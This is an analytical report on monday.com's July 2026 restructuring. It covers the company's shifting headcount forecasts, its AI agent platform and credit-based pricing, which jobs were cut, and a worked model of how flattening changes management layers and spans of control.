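# Monday.com's removal of management layers in its July 2026 restructuring

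## monday.com and its path to the July 2026 announcement

On 22 July 2026 monday.com, an Israeli company that makes software for organising work, announced that it would lay off about 620 people, roughly 20% of its staff. It also promised to remove layers of management and form smaller teams with more freedom to make decisions. According to Ynetnews' *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce in AI overhaul*, the company described the restructuring as a way to fit the organisation to a product it had just rebuilt around AI. It denied that this was a short-term cost cut or that AI was replacing the people who left.

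The announcement reversed the company's headcount plans. In November 2025 its chief financial officer expected the workforce to grow by about a fifth in 2026. Ten weeks before the announcement, he told investors that headcount would stay largely flat for the rest of the year.

### The company and its product

Roy Mann and Eran Zinman founded monday.com in 2012 and still run it from Tel Aviv as co-chief executives. They launched the software in 2014 and took the company public on the Nasdaq in June 2021, at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Its customers include Philips, McDonald's and Uber. The company reported over 250,000 customers at the end of 2025 in its annual report to US regulators, *Form 20-F* (2026).

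The basic unit of the software is a board, a shared table in which each row is a piece of work and the columns hold details such as its owner, status and due date. Users can add automations, which carry out routine steps, and dashboards, which collect figures from many boards. The company also sells versions for sales teams, marketing campaigns, service desks and software developers, but the general product, monday work management, still brings in most of the revenue. A team of two can use the software free. Larger teams buy a subscription, traditionally priced per seat, meaning per paid user.

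That model produced fast growth, with revenue rising 41% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, when it reached $1,232 million. The company went from a net loss of $1.9 million in 2023 to a net profit of $118.7 million in 2025. Its customers fall into two groups that behaved quite differently in the months before July. Small customers mostly sign up on the website without speaking to anyone, which the company calls its "no-touch" business, while large ones buy through sales staff. By the end of 2025, customers who each paid more than $50,000 a year accounted for 41% of annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given date.

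### Layers, spans and flattening

A hypothetical firm illustrates the terms used in the July announcement. It has one chief executive and 64 individual contributors, who do the work directly and manage nobody. If every manager has four direct reports, the firm needs 16 team leaders to manage the individual contributors and four department heads to manage the team leaders. The department heads report to the chief executive. A management layer is one level of managers between the chief executive and the individual contributors, so this firm has two layers, with 20 managers in total. The span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager, which is four at every level of this firm.

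If the span doubles to eight, eight team leaders are enough for the 64 individual contributors, and the chief executive can supervise all eight without department heads in between. Removing layers in this way is called flattening. The firm goes from 20 managers to eight and keeps all its individual contributors, while the other 12 managers either leave or go back to doing the work themselves. A request from an individual contributor to the chief executive now passes through one manager instead of two, but each team leader has twice as many people to manage.

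Part of what monday.com promised in July already appeared in its *Form 20-F*, filed in March, which describes its 875-person product development group as a set of "small and agile teams" that make independent decisions and release a new version of the software almost every day. The filing also lists the growing complexity of the company's structure among the risks to the business. Management therefore saw complexity as a problem at least four months before the layoffs, but its stated response at the time was to expand its controls and reporting systems, and the passage does not mention removing managers.

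### From 30% growth to a 20% cut

monday.com cut its hiring plans in steps, and its executives gave a somewhat different reason each time. On 10 November 2025, chief financial officer Eliran Glazer told analysts that the company had 3,018 employees at the end of September, 151 more than three months earlier. He still expected headcount to grow by about 30% over 2025, according to the Refinitiv StreetEvents transcript, *Q3 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Growth was slightly lower, at 26%, and the company ended the year with 3,155 employees. Those figures imply that it had about 2,500 employees at the end of 2024 and made a net gain of about 650 during 2025.

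Glazer expected growth closer to 20% in 2026, a figure the company had first given at its investor day in September. He said the company had already made most of its investment in staff. Despite the slower hiring, the company had not yet lowered its ambitions, and on the same call Glazer repeated a target of $1.8 billion in revenue for 2027.

By 9 February 2026, monday.com had cut its planned headcount growth for the year to "in the mid-teens percentage range", mainly in sales and research and development, according to LSEG StreetEvents' *Q4 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Glazer also stopped discussing the 2027 targets, citing the changing AI landscape and uneven demand in the no-touch business. Mann said winning customers in that business had become more expensive and the returns had fallen below their historical level. The company forecast revenue growth of 18% to 19% for 2026,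 down from 27%. *Monday.com Q4 and FY2025 Earnings* (Law, 2026) reported that the shares fell roughly 15% before the market opened. In March a shareholder sued the company and some of its directors and officers over its earlier forecasts, a claim monday.com rejects.

Even then, the company was preparing for a larger workforce. According to *Form 20-F*, dated 13 March, it planned to add 118,000 square feet to its 230,000 square feet of offices in Tel Aviv by the end of 2026, to open an office in Atlanta, and to keep expanding its direct sales force.

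The next change came on 11 May, when Glazer said he expected headcount to stay "largely flat" for the rest of 2026. It stood at 3,211 at the end of March, only 56 more than at the end of December. This time he gave AI as the reason, citing productivity gains that it was "already delivering across our organization", according to LSEG StreetEvents' *Q1 2026 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Mann's evidence on the call covered only product development, which employed 875 of the 3,155 staff at the end of 2025. He credited AI with a 32% rise in output per developer since 2025 and a 38% cut in the time needed to bring a product to market. Both figures are the company's own measurements. He gave no comparable figure for sales, marketing or customer support, where the hiring slowdown also applied.

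On the day of the May call, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, compared the three forecasts for 2026, and his figures match the transcripts. Peers argued that people might learn more about AI's effect on jobs from companies that stop hiring than from companies that carry out mass layoffs. In July monday.com, which had already stopped hiring, carried out a mass layoff.

The 20% growth planned in November would have added about 630 people to the company's 3,155 employees during 2026, about as many as it decided to lay off. If headcount was still near 3,211 in July, a cut of 620 would leave about 2,590. That is some 1,200 fewer than the November plan implied for the end of the year, and it would undo nearly all of the company's headcount growth since the end of 2024. Of the 620 people to be laid off, 350 worked in Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *monday.com to lay off 620, as it adapts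 to AI*.

### The May relaunch

In the first week of May, monday.com replaced monday work management as its core offering with the AI Work Platform, where people and AI agents work in one shared workspace. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The company had described itself as an "AI work platform" for some months before giving the product that name. Zinman told analysts that the change was "not a feature release or a rebrand".

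Users create an agent by describing in plain language what it should do, and can then place it anywhere in a sequence of tasks. The *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (Mann and Zinman, 2026) gives examples by department. In sales, agents research potential customers and follow up with them, and a salesperson closes the deal. In marketing, they produce and schedule copy and images. In recruitment, they screen applicants and arrange interviews, and in legal departments, they turn contract requests into first marked-up drafts. Agents from other suppliers can also open accounts on the platform. To handle the extra traffic, the company raised each board's capacity from 100,000 items to 10 million.

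The new agents had almost no sales record when the company began to reorganise around them. AI brought in about 10% of net new ARR in the first quarter of 2026, but Zinman said all of it came from older features, such as the assistant sidekick and vibe, a tool that builds small applications from a written request. The agents had been on sale for about a week at the time of the May call, and Zinman said he could not yet model their revenue. By 22 July they had been on sale for about eleven weeks.

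### Why AI threatens per-seat pricing

The relaunch was partly a response to a weakness in monday.com's per-seat pricing, which ties revenue to the number of people who use the software, not the amount of work they do with it. For example, a customer with 100 users would pay $24,000 a year at a hypothetical price of $20 per user per month. If AI agents let that customer do the same work with 70 people, the bill would drop to $16,800, even though the software would be at least as useful as before. This would hurt monday.com's growth as well as its existing income, because customers typically spend more over time by adding users. The company lists "decreases in the number of users at our customers" among the possible causes of lost business in its *Form 20-F*.

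Agents also raise costs because they use computing power every time they act. Ordinary users are cheap to serve, and monday.com has kept about 90% of its revenue after the direct costs of providing the software, but Glazer said in May that he expected this margin to fall to the mid-80s. With a fixed price per seat, a customer who ran many agents would cost the company more without paying more.

Investors also worried that customers might use AI to build their own replacements for software like monday.com's. UC Today, a trade publication, described the July restructuring as a response to that pressure and a bet that agents can do what a copied interface cannot. On the May call, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked about Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two products from the AI company Anthropic that had spread quickly in the preceding months. Mann replied that many customers had bought Claude, and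 that he wanted such outside agents to work inside monday.com with their own seats.

The company responded to the pricing problem by charging for both people and AI. From 6 May new customers bought seats for their staff and, separately, credits that the AI features use up. An analyst on the call put the price at one cent per credit. At that rate the customer in the example above would have to use 720,000 credits a year to make up for the 30 lost seats. The analyst was concerned that such bills could balloon. Casey George, the chief revenue officer, answered that customers would be able to see who was using credits and for what. Globes' *monday.com beats analysts, announces strategic change* reported that existing customers will move to the new pricing later, but George said that they would do so by choice and over a couple of years. Glazer's forecast for 2026 assumed that the change would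 have no effect on revenue, so the company was still making its money mainly from seats when the layoffs came.

It is less clear whether AI had already begun to reduce the number of seats, though by the company's account in May the threat to per-seat pricing still lay in the future. Jackson Ader of KeyBanc asked that month whether monday.com was already seeing slower seat growth or was changing its prices in anticipation. George said that demand for seats had not weakened, and that seats at medium-sized and large customers were growing at double-digit rates. He gave no total, so outsiders could not check whether losses among small customers offset that growth. Executives did acknowledge weakness in the no-touch business, which they attributed mainly to the rising cost of online advertising. Glazer also expected existing customers' spending to grow a little more slowly by the end of the year,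 because the price rises of earlier years were dropping out of the comparison.

By the day of the July announcement, monday.com's shares had lost about half their value since January and more than 80% since their peak. Other software companies' shares had also dropped sharply as investors reassessed the industry, so the fall cannot be read as investors' judgment of monday.com alone.

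## Who lost their jobs and what is undisclosed

monday.com gave a total for the July layoffs, and press reports add that a little over half of the jobs were in Israel. In August Casey George, the chief revenue officer, described in general terms which jobs had gone in sales and customer support. The number of managers among the people who left appears neither in press accounts of the announcement nor in the August earnings call, although removing management layers was one of the company's stated aims.

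### Number and timing

Monday.com disclosed the restructuring in a Form 6-K, which foreign companies listed in the United States use to report material news to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *'Painful Decision'* (Kovar, 2026) quotes the filing, which gives the reduction as about 20% of the current workforce. The number of people affected comes from a letter that Mann and Zinman sent to employees, which Zinman posted on LinkedIn.

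Reports on the day gave the number of layoffs as either 620 or 630. Globes first published its story as *monday.com to lay off 630, as it adapts to AI* (2026), then changed the headline to 620, though the letter it quotes still has 630. The figure of 620 is better supported, because Kovar and CTech's *Monday.com cuts 20% of workforce as it restructures for the AI era* both give it in their accounts of the same letter. Either number rounds to 20% of the 3,169 people monday.com employed at the end of June.

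Reports also differ on the date of the filing. The Next Web's *Monday.com is cutting 20 percent of its workforce* puts it on a Tuesday, but Kovar dates it to Wednesday, 22 July, the day Israeli outlets reported the announcement.

The date when the last people left is less clear. On 28 July, Kovar described the layoffs as still in progress. According to LSEG's *Q2 2026 monday.com Ltd. Earnings Call* (2026), Mann told analysts on 10 August that the company had reduced its workforce on 22 July, while Glazer spoke of the restructuring as unfinished, and neither gave an end date.

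A few weeks earlier, in June, employees had heard Zinman say that AI would only increase the company's headcount, according to *מאנדיי התעקשו שאין צורך בפיטורים נרחבים. פתאום הכול השתנה*, a Hebrew article for Globes (Weizberg, 2026). Zinman also rejected the example of Wix, an Israeli website-building company that had announced about 920 job cuts in May.

### Location

About 350 of the 620 jobs, or 56%, were in Israel. The English report in Globes said these 350 people were half the staff at the company's Tel Aviv development centre, which would mean only about 700 people worked there. That seems too few, since product development alone employed 875 people, most of them in Israel, and the headquarters staff also work in Tel Aviv.

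Gilead (2026), in *פיטורים נרחבים במאנדיי*, also for Globes, reported in Hebrew that more than half of the people losing their jobs were in Israel, which fits 350 out of 620 or 630. The English version probably misreported this share of the layoffs as a share of the Tel Aviv staff. It also placed all 350 in Tel Aviv, whereas Harari (2026), in *Hundreds of hi-tech workers to be laid off*, reported 350 layoffs across Israel, most of them from the Tel Aviv offices.

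That leaves about 270 people in other countries. monday.com runs its North American business from New York, but the July reports do not break that number down by country.

### Which jobs went

As a rough baseline, *Form 20-F* lists 2,280 people outside product development at the end of 2025, working in sales, marketing, customer support, administration and other functions. If the layoffs had been proportional to headcount, product development would have lost about 172 people and the rest of the company about 448.

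On the August call, several analysts asked how the cuts were distributed. Brent Thill of Jefferies said an earlier answer had left the changes in sales unclear. George replied that the cuts in the go-to-market organisation, which sells to and supports customers, had mainly affected "non-quota carriers and down-market resources".

A quota carrier is a salesperson with a personal sales target. Staff without one can include people who train salespeople, analyse sales data or look after existing customers, but George did not list the affected jobs. Down-market resources are the people who deal with smaller customers, whose demand had been weakest.

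George said that selling to small customers was less efficient and that monday.com could rely more on its partners, the outside firms that sell and set up its software. Some of the work of the people who left may therefore move to other companies, whether or not those firms use AI. Tyler Manee of Ability Ops, a 13-person partner firm, told Kovar he did not expect the layoffs to affect his business, except by encouraging it to use more AI.

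Billy Fitzsimmons of Piper Sandler then asked which roles the layoffs had affected most, by category of spending. George again answered only for his own organisation. He repeated the two groups and added a third change: "We flattened the organization". This was the most direct link any executive on the call made between the removal of layers and cuts in a particular department. George did not say how many sales managers had left, or whether they made up a large part of the cuts.

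No executive gave figures for layoffs in product development, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. Zinman said that research and development remained a big investment, but spending could hold up even with fewer developers. Mann pointed out that the strong shekel raises the dollar cost of those based in Israel. Zinman also said that monday dev, the version of the product for software developers, now received less attention than the versions for sales teams and service desks, but he did not connect that change to the layoffs.

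The location of the cuts does not show which roles were eliminated either. More than half of the cuts were in Israel, where most of the company's developers work, but many of its headquarters staff work there too.

### Where hiring continues

In the 6-K, monday.com said it expected to keep hiring "in key strategic areas throughout 2026". It told employees that some existing roles would change and that it would create new ones, according to CTech.

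On the August call, George named two areas. The first was forward deployed engineers, who work with customers to put AI tools and agents into use. The second was sales staff for medium-sized and large customers, a group he expected to grow over the year.

Zinman was more cautious about the second area. Matthew Bullock of Bank of America noted that the number of salespeople serving large companies had been growing by more than 20% a year, and asked whether the growth would continue. Zinman said he expected the number to be flat overall. The two answers may be compatible, since George's group also included staff who sell to medium-sized customers, and a team that grew early in the year could stay level from August and still end the year larger. Even so, Zinman was describing a pause in a part of the company that monday.com had planned in March to keep expanding.

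Glazer's headcount forecast also leaves little room for hiring beyond replacing people who leave in the ordinary way. He expected the company to end 2026 with about 20% fewer people than at the end of 2025, or roughly 2,520. That is close to the 2,549 left after subtracting 620 from the June headcount.

The week before the layoffs, the board cancelled 10.875 million unissued shares reserved for employee incentives, CTech reported. The cancellation is consistent with slower hiring. The company said it wanted to avoid diluting shareholders unnecessarily, and that the change would not affect stock options or restricted shares employees already held.

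### Terms of departure

Mann and Zinman promised departing employees financial assistance, accelerated stock vesting, continued medical coverage and emotional support, according to The Jerusalem Post's *monday.com to cut 20% of global workforce*. Accelerated vesting gives employees some shares earlier than originally scheduled. Those shares were worth about half as much as in January. Mann and Zinman also said they were contacting other technology companies that were hiring, and that monday.com would help connect departing employees with them.

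The reports do not give the size of the packages or the notice periods. The company expected to spend $30 million to $35 million on severance, benefits and related costs, an average of about $48,000 to $56,000 for each of 620 people. Pay levels and employment laws differ across the countries involved, so the average gives little idea of what any one employee received.

Israeli law entitles every employee, including the 350 people affected there, to a hearing over a dismissal, where they can argue for keeping their job. When Intel laid off employees in Israel in 2025, for example, it met those it had selected and offered them a choice between a voluntary retirement package and a formal hearing, according to CTech's *Intel issues ultimatum to employees*.

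An employer is supposed to hold the hearing before it decides whether to dismiss someone. Deciding in advance exposes it to legal risk, according to Walla's *שימוע לפני פיטורים* (2026), a guide based on the advice of the labour lawyer Shani Marom. A company can still announce how many jobs it plans to cut, but in principle the individual dismissals remain undecided until the hearings are over. The figure of 350, which Globes called an estimate, is therefore best read as the number of people monday.com planned to dismiss in Israel. The July reports do not cover how the company conducted the hearings or whether anyone kept their job as a result.

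### What monday.com left undisclosed

When Kovar asked for more information in July, monday.com's spokespeople declined and referred him to the filing and Zinman's letter. The press accounts of those documents do not contain the following facts, and the executives did not supply them on the August call:

- how many managers left the company
- how many managers stayed and became individual contributors
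- how many management layers the company had before the restructuring, and how many it has now
- the average span of control before and after
- how the 620 jobs divide by department and by seniority
- how the company chose the people who left
- how many new positions it plans to create, and how many of them will go to existing staff

The first four matter most for judging the flattening. Without them, the best guess is that most of the 620 people laid off were not managers. Almost every employee has one manager, so the number of managers in a company is roughly its headcount divided by the average number of people each manager supervises. That average is unknown for monday.com, but at a hypothetical six, its 3,169 employees would have had about 530 managers, fewer than the number of people it laid off.

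If managers made up half of the 620 people dismissed, the company would have cut nearly 60% of its managers. Those remaining would then have had an average of about 12 direct reports, twice as many as before. If managers had left at the same rate as everyone else, about 100 would have gone and the average would have stayed at six. A company that removes layers would normally lose more managers than that, but some can move into other work at the company. monday.com could therefore have removed a whole layer even if most of the people it dismissed were not managers.

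## The new structure and the part AI plays in it

In their July letter, Mann and Zinman told employees to expect fewer management layers, smaller teams with more authority, and a new model for selling to and supporting customers. The version on LinkedIn, "Building monday.com for its next chapter", came with questions and answers. On the August earnings call, executives added some detail about the product and sales teams.

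In the passage Kovar quotes from the Form 6-K, a regulatory filing, monday.com describes its aim as "a leaner, more focused operating model" suited to the AI Work Platform, but does not mention management layers. The company promised to remove them in the letter, its press statement and its executives' later remarks.

### Why the founders wanted a different organisation

The founders wrote that over the previous nine months, monday.com had moved from helping customers manage work to doing the work for them. They had concluded that a new product and strategy were not enough, because they had built the organisation for the earlier business.

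The letter dated the shift to nine months earlier, in October 2025. Ynetnews reported a slightly later date from Mann, who said in June, when he launched the company's investment fund for AI start-ups, that the shift had begun about six months before. On either date, the company kept planning for a larger workforce for months after changing its vision for the product. The founders either reached their conclusion about the organisation late or did not disclose it at first.

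Zinman discussed the changes on the company's own podcast, in an episode of Startup for Startup's *Version Update* (2026) first released in Hebrew in February. He talked about how to keep 3,000 employees engaged while their work was changing and before anyone knew where the change would end. The episode's description mentions internal changes "in the making" but no plan to remove managers.

In another February episode, Startup for Startup's *Facing The Innovator's Dilemma* (2026), Mann and Zinman discussed the conflict between the urgent demands of existing customers and the need to bet on AI. This conflict affects how a company organises its teams, because a team with both jobs needs someone to decide which comes first. If many teams share engineers or a budget, those decisions tend to go up to senior managers while the teams wait.

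### Fewer management layers

In the questions and answers, the company said that under the old organisation, "work that could have been done in a few days took many months" in many cases, with repeated meetings and "endless friction", according to CTech. It said that this had frustrated everyone and was not the employees' fault, and blamed complexity that had built up as monday.com grew.

Suppose a software change takes three days of work but needs approval from four people in turn, each of whom considers requests at a meeting held every two weeks. The change could wait up to eight weeks for approval. If the company drops two of the approvals, the longest wait falls to four weeks.

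Removing a management layer has this effect only if the managers who left had to approve changes and nobody takes over that role. If the four people are a lawyer, a security specialist, a designer and the head of another product team, the change will still need four approvals after the company removes a whole layer. The complaint about meetings and friction is consistent with either situation. monday.com did not give an example of a delayed project or say how many there were, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from managers.

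The founders promised that the company would emerge with "clearer priorities, fewer layers, faster decisions, and greater ownership", but they set no target for the number of layers or the time a decision should take. The company published no evidence of its own with the announcement that flattening generally speeds up decisions, so evidence on that question has to come from research on other organisations.

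### Smaller teams with broader ownership

The second change is meant to give teams more say in decisions. According to Globes, the company's press statement said a simpler structure would let teams act faster and "restore clear and broader 'ownership' of projects". Ownership here usually means that one team is responsible for a project from start to finish. The word "restore" implies that teams once had this responsibility and lost it. In August, Mann similarly promised teams "real decision-making authority".

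This is hard to reconcile with what monday.com told investors in March. Its *Form 20-F* described small product teams that made independent decisions and released software almost daily. Both accounts could be true if teams were free to make small changes to their own part of the product but got stuck on projects that involved other departments. The company has not offered this or any other explanation.

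Monday.com had already tried a faster way of working in product development. In the podcast interview *How monday.com paused its roadmap for 30 days*, Sergei Liakhovetsky, a vice-president of research and development, describes a month in which the company stopped its planned product work and put 700 engineers on a single goal. He and the rest of the leadership team ran the month under a strict "zero-bureaucracy policy".

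The experiment suggests that managers could suspend some procedures without first changing who reported to whom. It is weaker evidence for permanent autonomy, because leadership set one priority for everyone during the pause, which removes most conflicts between teams. Autonomous teams choose many of their own priorities, so they can conflict more often.

Smaller teams also make it harder to remove layers. If every team has its own manager, halving the size of the teams doubles the number of team managers. In the hypothetical firm with 64 individual contributors, teams of eight need eight managers and teams of four need 16. The firm can still have a single layer with teams of four, but only in one of these ways:

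- The chief executive supervises all 16 team managers directly.
- Each manager runs two teams, so that eight managers are enough.
- Some teams work without a manager of their own, and an experienced individual contributor leads the daily work.

The first arrangement puts the extra load on the top of the company, and the second puts it on the team managers, who each have eight direct reports although their teams have only four members. In the third, individual contributors take on some of a manager's work without necessarily having a manager's authority or pay. monday.com has promised smaller teams and fewer layers but hasn't said how it combines them.

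### Separate teams for monday CRM and monday service

The most concrete information about the new teams came on the August call. Zinman announced that monday CRM, the version of the software for sales and customer relationships, and monday service, the version for service desks, would each have its own product development, go-to-market approach and investment plan. He said the two products had different buyers, tasks to support and uses for AI.

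Steven Enders of Citi asked how the new management structure would affect the adoption of these products. Zinman replied that the company had made the layoffs partly to change the structure and let teams move faster. It wanted CRM and service in particular to "reduce dependencies with other teams", according to LSEG.

A dependency exists when one team cannot finish its work until another acts. Suppose the CRM team wants an agent that follows up with potential customers, and the agent needs a new kind of automation. If a central team builds automations for every product, the CRM team has to wait its turn, whereas it could start at once if its own developers could build the automation. This would shorten the wait even if the number of management layers stayed the same, so any gain in speed at CRM and service may come more from how the work is divided than from removing layers.

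Dedicated teams also have drawbacks. Two teams may build nearly the same feature, and their versions may not work well together. That would be a particular problem for monday.com, which markets its product as one workspace that people and agents share. Teams will probably still have to share responsibility for some common parts, such as boards and permissions. This is compatible with Zinman's remarks, which were about reducing dependencies rather than eliminating them.

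The rest of the product range has changed less clearly. Zinman said the general product, work management, had "essentially" become the AI workspace for teams and was developing very fast. monday dev was getting less attention while the company rethought its strategy for it. He summed up the approach as "Fewer things, more focus" and said the restructuring followed the same logic. Ranking the products may itself speed up the teams, because they no longer compete on equal terms for the same people and money.

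### Closer work with customers

The third change responds to a problem Zinman described to analysts in August: many customers want to use AI but do not know how to introduce it. A small team can learn to use a board without help, but an agent that handles contract requests needs access to the right documents, instructions that fit the customer's procedures, and someone to check its results. The founders therefore promised more help setting up the software and more time on customers' premises.

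monday.com gave much of this work to its forward deployed engineers. Mark Schappel of Loop Capital asked whether they were mainly there to set up the software, to help sell it or to take part in developing it. Zinman did not choose among the three. He said that the engineers had completed a few successful projects and that the company planned to expand the team significantly. He expected their work to bring larger contracts, closer relationships and access to more senior buyers, so they appear to have both a technical and a sales purpose. He did not say how many there were.

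The executives disagreed about how new this was. Zinman called it a strategic shift that would not happen overnight. George described the changes in sales to larger customers as "just a continuation with some acceleration" of the past year's work, and said the sales team needed no big training programme. Asked by Raimo Lenschow of Barclays, Glazer confirmed that the company was keeping its way of selling and expected only general disruption.

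These statements are consistent if most salespeople keep selling much as before, increasingly to larger customers, while a new and still small group of engineers joins them. That is a smaller change than the "new go-to-market model" in the founders' letter. It also brings staff closer to only some customers, since George wanted partners to handle more of the sales to small ones.

This part of the plan has little to do with management layers. On-site work takes more staff time per customer than selling through a website, so the company needs more employees for it while cutting jobs elsewhere. An engineer at a customer's premises may benefit from making decisions without asking several managers, but the executives did not make that argument.

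### Three claims about AI

monday.com's executives have made or rejected three different claims about AI, and press reports on the layoffs often run them together. One is that AI has changed the product, so customers need more help and the company must organise itself differently. Another is that AI tools make employees more productive, so the company can grow without hiring at its former pace. The company has denied the third, that AI is replacing the employees who lost their jobs. The table sorts its main statements by the claim they support.

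| Statement | Source | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation built for the earlier business does not suit the AI era (letter, July) | CTech | AI has changed the product |
| AI is changing what customers expect of software (press statement, July) | Ynetnews | AI has changed the product |
| Many customers need help to introduce AI (Zinman, August) | LSEG | AI has changed the product |
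| AI tools have raised productivity and allowed growth with slower hiring (management, July) | CTech | AI makes employees more productive |
| The use of AI inside the company is "an accelerator of our growth" (questions and answers, July) | Kovar | AI makes employees more productive |
| The 2026 forecast takes account of efficiency from internal AI (Glazer, August) | LSEG | AI makes employees more productive |
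| The company did not make the decision in order to replace people with AI (questions and answers, July) | Kovar | Denies that AI is replacing employees |
| Work of a few days took many months (questions and answers, July) | CTech | None of the three |

The company's case depends mostly on its claim about the product. That claim explains the new work with customers well, because agents are harder to introduce than boards, and it gives a plausible reason for separate CRM and service teams. The founders had been making the argument since the winter. In a February episode of Startup for Startup, they said customers would no longer accept software that left them to do the thinking and carry out each step of a task. The Next Web noted that Wix had also cited competition from AI when it cut staff in May.

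The same claim explains the removal of management layers less well. By the company's account, the delays came from complexity that built up over years of growth, and they would have been a problem even if it sold no AI. AI is mainly a reason to hurry. The press statement linked flattening to "the required speed and focus", and taking months over a decision does more harm when a company's market is changing quickly. That is a reasonable argument for fixing the problem in 2026, but it does not show that an AI product needs fewer managers than other products.

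In May, monday.com used the productivity claim to explain why it was keeping headcount flat, so the claim does not by itself explain a cut. If AI tools let each of 100 employees do 20% more work, management can choose to keep all 100 and do 20% more, or to do the same amount of work with about 83. In July, the company said it saw AI as a way to grow, which corresponds to the first option, but it reduced its workforce by a fifth.

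In August Glazer forecast that monday.com's revenue would grow 19% to 20% in 2026 and that it would end the year with about 20% fewer employees. Monday.com therefore expects to serve a growing business with fewer people, and Glazer said the forecast took into account, among other things, the company's own use of AI. The figures do not imply that each employee will do 50% more work, because most of a subscription company's revenue in any year comes from existing customers, and monday.com had its larger workforce for more than half of 2026.

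The company said that it had not made the decision "to reduce costs or replace people with AI", but this denial covers only its purpose. It leaves open whether AI tools now do some of the work of the people who left, or whether management would have considered so large a cut possible without those tools. Globes reported a broader denial, in which the company said that the change was not the product of AI-based efficiency either. That is difficult to reconcile with management's statement that AI had allowed it to grow with slower hiring, unless the productivity gains affected only future hiring and not the layoffs.

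The founders had spoken more openly about replacement in February, though of tasks rather than jobs. The description of their podcast episode lists three ways to build AI deeply into a company: "replacing human tasks", making employees far more capable, and letting people do work they are not trained to do, such as coding or design. The episode was about software in general as well as monday.com, so it is not evidence of a plan to lay people off. An employee who hands some tasks to AI may spend the time on others. But if AI takes over enough of a department's tasks, the department can do the same work with fewer people, even if AI has not replaced any single employee.

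The best way to test the denial would be to trace what happened to the work of the 620 people. The company could have stopped doing some of it, passed some to the remaining staff or to partners, and given some to AI agents. George described one such transfer, with partners taking on more of the sales to small customers. There is no comparable account for the other jobs, so the denial remains unverified. The Next Web doubted the official explanation for a different reason, asking whether such announcements were AI washing, or presenting ordinary cost cuts as a consequence of AI.

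### Whether AI takes over managers' work

In its statements about the restructuring, Monday.com does not assign AI any of a manager's tasks, such as collecting progress reports, coordinating people's work, approving decisions, or hiring and assessing staff. By contrast, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block has proposed a system that records and tracks a company's decisions, discussions and plans (Fortune, 2026).

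monday.com would be well placed to attempt something similar, because its boards and dashboards already do part of this work. A manager who can look up the state of each task there needs fewer progress reports, and an agent could remind people of deadlines or prepare a summary. With less time spent on such work, one manager could supervise more people. It would be a natural argument for a company that sells the software, and its executives did not make it when they explained the layoffs.

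They relied instead on changing people's authority. Teams were to make more decisions themselves, which reduces the need for approval, and to depend less on each other, which reduces the need for coordination. When a manager leaves, someone else still has to do the hiring, training and assessment for that manager's team, and the company has not said who does this or whether AI tools help.

### What is missing from the description

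The executives named products and aims but did not say who manages whom or who can decide what. This gap is clearest at monday CRM and monday service. The executives announced that each has its own developers and go-to-market approach, but that could be true under two quite different reporting structures.

In one arrangement, a single manager runs monday CRM and supervises both its developers and its salespeople. If the two groups disagree about which feature to build next, that manager can decide. In the other, the CRM developers report to the head of product development and the CRM salespeople to the chief revenue officer. Both groups work only on CRM, but a serious disagreement between them may have to go to the co-chief executives, Mann and Zinman, because no one below them has authority over both groups. The first arrangement gives a product team much more independence than the second.

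The August earnings call is weak evidence for the second arrangement. George spoke for sales across the company, including the cuts, the new engineers and the plans for larger customers, and neither CRM nor service had its own speaker. But earnings calls usually feature only a few top executives, so the company could have a head of CRM who wasn't on the call.

The limits of the teams' new authority are also unclear, because Mann promised them authority to make decisions without saying which ones. A team might be free to choose its next feature but still need permission to hire someone, change a price or spend money on computing for AI. An employee on one of these teams would learn more about the new structure from a list of what still needs a manager's approval than from the number of layers above the team.

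## What removing management layers does to an organisation

Outsiders cannot calculate how flat monday.com has become without its layer counts and spans of control (the number of direct reports per manager). In a hypothetical firm of about the same size, cutting a fifth of the staff barely reduces the number of layers unless the remaining managers also take on more direct reports. Whether removing layers speeds up decisions depends on what the departing managers did, who takes over their work, and how busy the remaining managers become.

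### How much a smaller workforce flattens a firm

If a firm has N employees, including the chief executive, and every manager has s direct reports, it has (N − 1) / s managers, including the chief executive.

The number of levels follows from adding up the pyramid. The chief executive has s direct reports, they have s² direct reports between them, and so on down to the lowest level, L. The total, 1 + s + s² + … + s^L, has to equal N. Solving for L gives the number of levels below the chief executive:

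L = ln(N(s − 1) + 1) / ln(s) − 1

Individual contributors make up the lowest of these levels, so the firm has L − 1 management layers. The table applies both formulas to a firm that starts with 3,100 people and cuts a fifth of them. The spans are illustrative, though six is close to the median of five to six that Harter reports for US managers in *Span of Control*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup.

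| Employees | Span of control | Managers | Levels below the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | 6 | 517 | 4.4 |
| 2,480 | 6 | 413 | 4.3 |
| 2,480 | 8 | 310 | 3.7 |
| 2,480 | 10.7 | 232 | 3.3 |

If the span stays at six, the firm loses about 100 managers but only about a tenth of a level. Each level holds six times as many people as the one above it, so to lose a whole level through layoffs alone, the firm would have to shrink to about a sixth of its original size, or some 520 people.

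Wider spans have a much larger effect. At 2,480 employees, going from six direct reports per manager to eight removes more than half a level. Removing a full level takes a span of nearly 11, which cuts the number of managers from 413 to 232 and gives each almost twice as many direct reports.

Real firms have whole levels, so a fraction in the table means that the lowest level is only partly full. Removing that level can take a smaller increase in span than the formula suggests. With at most six direct reports per manager, a chief executive and four levels can hold 1,555 people, so a firm of 2,480 needs a fifth level. With at most seven, four levels can hold 2,801. The firm could raise its maximum span from six to seven and truthfully announce that it had removed a layer, although people in the parts that never had a fifth level might hardly notice. A count of removed layers is therefore of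 little use without the spans before and after.

### What management layers do

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) sorts economists' explanations for management layers into three groups. In the first, managers collect and pass on information, because a chief executive can absorb only so much of it. In the second, they solve problems that the people below them cannot. In the third, they align employees' interests with the firm's through supervision and the prospect of promotion. Managers also settle disputes between teams and coach the people who report to them.

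A single decision can involve most of these tasks. Suppose a customer offers to sign a three-year contract in return for a large discount, and the finance team objects. The salesperson's team leader describes the offer to the head of the department, who has seen similar deals go wrong. The department head overrules finance on the discount but insists on payment in advance, then explains the reasoning so that the salesperson can handle the next such offer alone.

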